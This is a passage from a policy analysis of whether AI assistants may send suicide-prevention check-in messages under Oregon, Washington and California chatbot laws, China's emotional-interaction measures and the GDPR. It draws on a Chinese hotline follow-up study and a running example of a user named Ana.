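Even people who accept follow-up can be hard to reach. The Chinese hotline study described earlier, *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, left out everyone who refused follow-up at the end of the call. Counsellors told the remaining callers when to expect the next call, then tried to call them after a day, a week and a month, and three more times over the year. If a caller didn't answer at the agreed time, they rang three times that day.

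They still never reached 17.2% of the 2,000 callers, and the callers they missed had reported high suicidal intent more often than the rest. This is worrying, although the published test result implies a modest gap of roughly seven percentage points.

A company that offered check-ins by consent would have the same problem, and probably a worse one. It would get no replies from people who left before it asked, people who refused, or people who agreed but never answered. If it judged the feature by the replies it received, it would be relying on the people who were easiest to reach.

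None of this justifies messaging people who have refused, but it does mean that a company needs a plan beyond offering to send a message. Someone who turns down a message on Tuesday should still get the light offer if she opens the app on Friday, unless she has asked the assistant not to bring the subject up.

The Chinese study also shows that permission to call someone can be used in ways the person doesn't expect. When counsellors couldn't reach a caller but a relative answered, they asked whether the caller had died by suicide. That was a sensible way to count deaths, but some relatives may have learned only then that the caller had been in danger. If Ana agrees to receive a message, she hasn't agreed to let anyone else find out why it was sent.

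### How a check-in could change an assistant's legal status

The most relevant US state laws are aimed mainly at companion chatbots, such as apps that play a friend or a lover. Whether a law also covers a general assistant depends on how it defines a companion. In Oregon, checking in on a user could affect whether the assistant is covered.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) defines an "artificial intelligence companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship or companionship with the user. To count, the system has to do this in all of these ways:

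1. It retains information from earlier sessions to personalise conversations and encourage continued engagement.
2. It asks "unprompted or unsolicited questions" that concern emotional topics and don't respond directly to what the user typed.
3. It sustains a dialogue about matters that are personal to the user.

An assistant with persistent memory arguably does the first already, and it does the third with many users. If it mostly waits for people to start the conversation, only the questions are missing. Asking Ana how she has been since Tuesday, when she has mentioned only a job application, could supply them. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to say nothing.

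The company could reasonably reply that an assistant asking one question about safety is not obviously designed to simulate a relationship, and that a safety memory isn't meant to personalise anything or encourage engagement. If Ana asked on Tuesday for a message, the question in it is arguably neither unprompted nor unsolicited, so her consent might help keep the assistant outside the definition. The law exempts productivity software, but only if it operates "solely" for that or another listed purpose, which is hard to claim about a product that people also confide in. No court has ruled on any of this, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

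In California and Washington, whether the law covers a system depends on what it can do. California's first chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across several interactions. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, because a system can be covered without being designed for companionship if it can recall past interactions and meet social needs when a user wants it to.

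The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has a similar definition without the part about social needs. LexBlog argues that this definition could cover much more than companion chatbots. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists general virtual assistants among the exclusions, but the enacted text excludes only virtual assistants that are stand-alone voice devices, such as smart speakers, and that don't sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to elicit emotional responses. An app like ChatGPT doesn't fit that description.

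The laws in California and Washington may well already cover the main assistants because of what they can do, so asking Ana a question would change little. In Oregon, though, a company might avoid the law by never asking.

### What companies must do after a disclosure

For adults, these laws require help at the time of the disclosure but barely address what comes later. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator (the company that makes it available) has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they made. Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar requirement that also covers eating disorders.

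A company could comply with either by giving Ana a helpline number on Tuesday and never mentioning it again. The reports would include her referral, but nobody would learn whether she called the helpline.

Oregon's law goes further by covering users who continue to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. For these users, the operator's protocol must use clinical best practices to establish how the companion "provides additional intervention". The law doesn't define that phrase, so it isn't clear whether operators must do more than provide further resources (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*).

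It is also unclear whether "continues" covers more than one conversation. If Ana mentions suicide on Tuesday and again on Friday, an assistant without memory would treat Friday's mention as the first and give her the same number. A safety memory would show that Tuesday's referral hadn't been enough. If courts decide that the duty carries over between conversations, Oregon would in effect require some memory of a crisis. But if Ana asks only about her job application on Friday, she hasn't mentioned suicide again, and Oregon's law doesn't require the assistant to ask about it.

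People injured because a company breaks the California or Oregon law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington treats a breach of its own law as a violation of the state's consumer protection act.

### Stricter rules for children

The rules for minors come much closer to regulating check-ins. If an operator in Washington knows that a user is under 18, or directs its chatbot at minors, it must take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that make the chatbot engage in or prolong an emotional relationship. The listed techniques include "reminding or prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship" and any statement suggesting that the minor needs to return frequently.

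This would cover many retention messages, which is presumably the point. It might also cover a message asking a suicidal 16-year-old to come back and talk. The company could argue that the law bans these prompts only when they are manipulative and prolong an emotional relationship, and that one safety message does neither. But the list can also be read as naming prompts that always count as manipulative, and it has no exception for safety or for a teenager who asked for the message. The company would have a stronger case if the message gave a helpline number, suggested talking to a trusted adult, and didn't invite the teenager back to the app.

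Oregon's rules for minors are less of an obstacle, because a plain message on Thursday does nothing they restrict. The rules apply when the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor. They restrict chatbots that simulate emotional dependence on the user, reward systems designed to maximise use, and, when a user wants to leave, messages that express false loneliness or are meant to cause guilt.

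California now has the most detailed rules. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties begin on 1 July. The law deletes SB 243's specific rules for known minors in January, and most of the replacements don't start until July, so for six months neither set appears to apply.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies to turn off persistent memory and push notifications by default for users under 18. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these settings. The law's definition of memory excludes "information necessary to ensure the child's safety", so a company could probably keep a short safety memory about a suicidal teenager. But the rule on push notifications has no such exception.

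In California, the assistant could remember what a 16-year-old told it and ask about it when she came back, but it usually couldn't send a notification to her phone. That fits the middle view quite well, though the legislature may not have had check-ins in mind. The law doesn't define push notifications, so it is unclear whether a company could send an email or text instead. Any message would also have to avoid encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support.

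Another default limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. The text makes no exception for a child in crisis. A company would have to work out how to end the session without abandoning the child, perhaps by connecting them to a helpline before the hour is up.

If the company determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a linked parent, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or it can give the child a quick way to connect directly with 988 or a similar service. If it notifies the parent, it must tell the child. The exception matters for a teenager whose parent might harm them, but the company may know very little about the family.

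### China's duty to contact someone

China's measures on emotional-interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026, require providers to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact when the user's life is threatened. They also forbid providers from inducing dependence.

The US laws described here don't require a company to tell anyone about a suicidal adult, and California lets the company refer even a child to a helpline instead. In China, whether the company must tell someone depends on the danger to the user, regardless of what the user prefers. Ana could agree only to a message on Thursday, and the provider there might still have to call her sister on Tuesday night.

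The duty to make contact and the ban on inducing dependence mostly don't conflict, because the contact goes to a person in the user's life, which draws the user towards someone other than the chatbot. A provider could comply with both without ever sending the user a follow-up. The two could conflict if the provider also messaged Ana every few days, because regulators might see the messages as a way of making her dependent.

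The duty could save people whom no voluntary feature would reach, including those who would never have named a contact for that purpose. But it also discourages disclosure and causes false alarms, as earlier sections described. And a provider can't call an emergency contact without a phone number, so the duty gives it a reason to collect more personal information from everyone, most of whom will never be in danger.

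It is less clear how much this affects general assistants. The measures cover emotional-interaction services, so they may not apply to an assistant that people use mainly for work, though they could if it starts asking users how they feel. It is also uncertain whether telling an assistant that you are thinking of ending your life, without mentioning a plan or time, counts as a threat to life.

### Health data in Europe

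The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, restricts the notes a company's assistant can keep about a user at risk. It treats information about someone's physical or mental health as a special category, which a company may not use unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. A note that a user "said she was thinking of ending her life" is almost certainly health data. A flag that software generates from her messages probably is too, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals something sensitive can fall into the special categories.

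The most natural exception for a check-in is explicit consent. Ana has to agree to a specific use after the company has told her what it is, and she must be free to refuse. Accepting general terms of service in the spring wouldn't be enough. She can withdraw her consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing was. If she agreed by tapping a button in the chat, the company can't make her search through the settings to withdraw.

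Another exception covers protecting someone's life, but only when the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent. It might apply to a user who has lost consciousness, but it is much harder to apply to someone who is typing clear sentences and could be asked for consent. A safety memory that users can't turn off is therefore difficult to defend in Europe on either ground. A company might argue instead that preventing suicide is a matter of substantial public interest, but that exception needs a basis in EU or national law.

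The GDPR has no special test for consent in a crisis. A regulator could think that Ana's consent on Tuesday was free and informed, or that she was too distressed to meaningfully agree to having her most sensitive information stored. Asking her again in Thursday's message would help, since she could then confirm or cancel with a clearer head.

### One message after two days

Suppose it is the autumn of 2027, when all of these laws are in force. On Tuesday night, after discussing the immediate danger with Ana, the assistant asks whether it may send her one message in two days. It says it will keep a note about the conversation for thirty days, then delete it. She says yes. On Thursday her phone shows a vague notification, and the message reads, "You asked me to write today. You don't need to reply. If things are still hard, you can ring the helpline or the person you chose on Tuesday."

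The table gives the likely answer in each place, assuming that the law covers the assistant:

| Where Ana lives | If she is an adult | If she is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Allowed | Allowed, with the extra rules for minors |
| Washington | Allowed | Uncertain, because it might count as prompting her to return |
| California | Allowed if the company has established that she is an adult | No push notification unless a linked parent has turned them on; email or text is uncertain |
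| European Union | Allowed with explicit consent | Probably allowed, but the value of her own consent is less certain |
| China | Probably allowed, but the provider may also have to contact someone | The same, and the person is likely to be her guardian |

None of these statutes clearly forbids sending the message to an adult. A company that doesn't send it to adults in the three states can't fairly cite these laws as the reason, apart from the concern about Oregon's definition.

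Adam's Law could still affect an adult in California. A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. If it does the second, it must keep push notifications off until it has actual knowledge that Ana isn't a child. Ticking a box to say she is over 18 may not be enough. When the operating system can't supply her age, as often happens in a web browser, the company has to meet the standard in California's social media law. Eichen and Leong report that the proposed rules under that law would not accept self-declaration but would accept facial age estimation or government identification. Few people will want to scan their face when they are in distress, so the company would need to have established Ana's age long before then.

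The 16-year-old's agreement counts for much less. In California, she can't turn on notifications even if she wants them, and she may be very reluctant to link a parent's account if her parents are part of the problem. In Washington, her agreement might help show that the message wasn't manipulative, but the text of the law doesn't make it a defence.

In the EU, the GDPR lets a child of 16 consent to an online service's use of ordinary personal data, and countries can lower the age to 13. That rule doesn't expressly cover the explicit consent needed for health data, so national law may matter. But under the regulation's preamble, services offering prevention or counselling directly to a child shouldn't need a parent's consent. A company could argue that a check-in is such a service, but that would seem inconsistent if it also insists that its assistant isn't a counsellor.

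The promise to delete the note after thirty days is reasonable on the evidence. In the Chinese hotline study, 163 of the 271 callers who attempted suicide and survived made their first attempt within a month of the call, as did six of the seven who died. Keeping the note for three months would cover about three-quarters of the survivors' first attempts, but the company would then hold the note for much longer on many people who had recovered.

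Thirty days also fits the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. In Europe, the company would have to delete the note sooner if Ana withdrew her consent and there was no other legal ground for keeping it. Oregon and Washington require companies to publish how many referrals they made, but a company can keep that count without keeping Ana's name. It is uncertain how long a Chinese provider might need to keep records to show that it had done its duty.

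California law could prevent a company from keeping the promise to a 16-year-old. If the company notifies her parent about an imminent threat, or learns that she has seriously harmed herself because of her conversations with the chatbot, it must preserve any record of a conversation that indicates a risk of self-harm for at least three years. It can't delete her account in that time. If it gives her direct access to 988 instead and learns of no such harm, the three-year rule doesn't seem to apply. Two teenagers could therefore disclose the same thing on the same night and, depending on how the companies responded, one would have the record erased in October while the other's was kept until 2030.

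The company therefore shouldn't simply tell her that the note will be gone in thirty days. It could say that it will delete the note then unless the law requires it to keep a record. That is accurate but may make her less willing to keep talking.

Companies may also find it easier to have one rule for everybody. Gluck expects some to apply Washington's hourly reminders for minors to all users, because it is difficult to work out who is a minor. If they handled follow-up messages the same way, an adult who had asked the assistant to message her on Thursday would not get the message, even though no law in her state forbade it.
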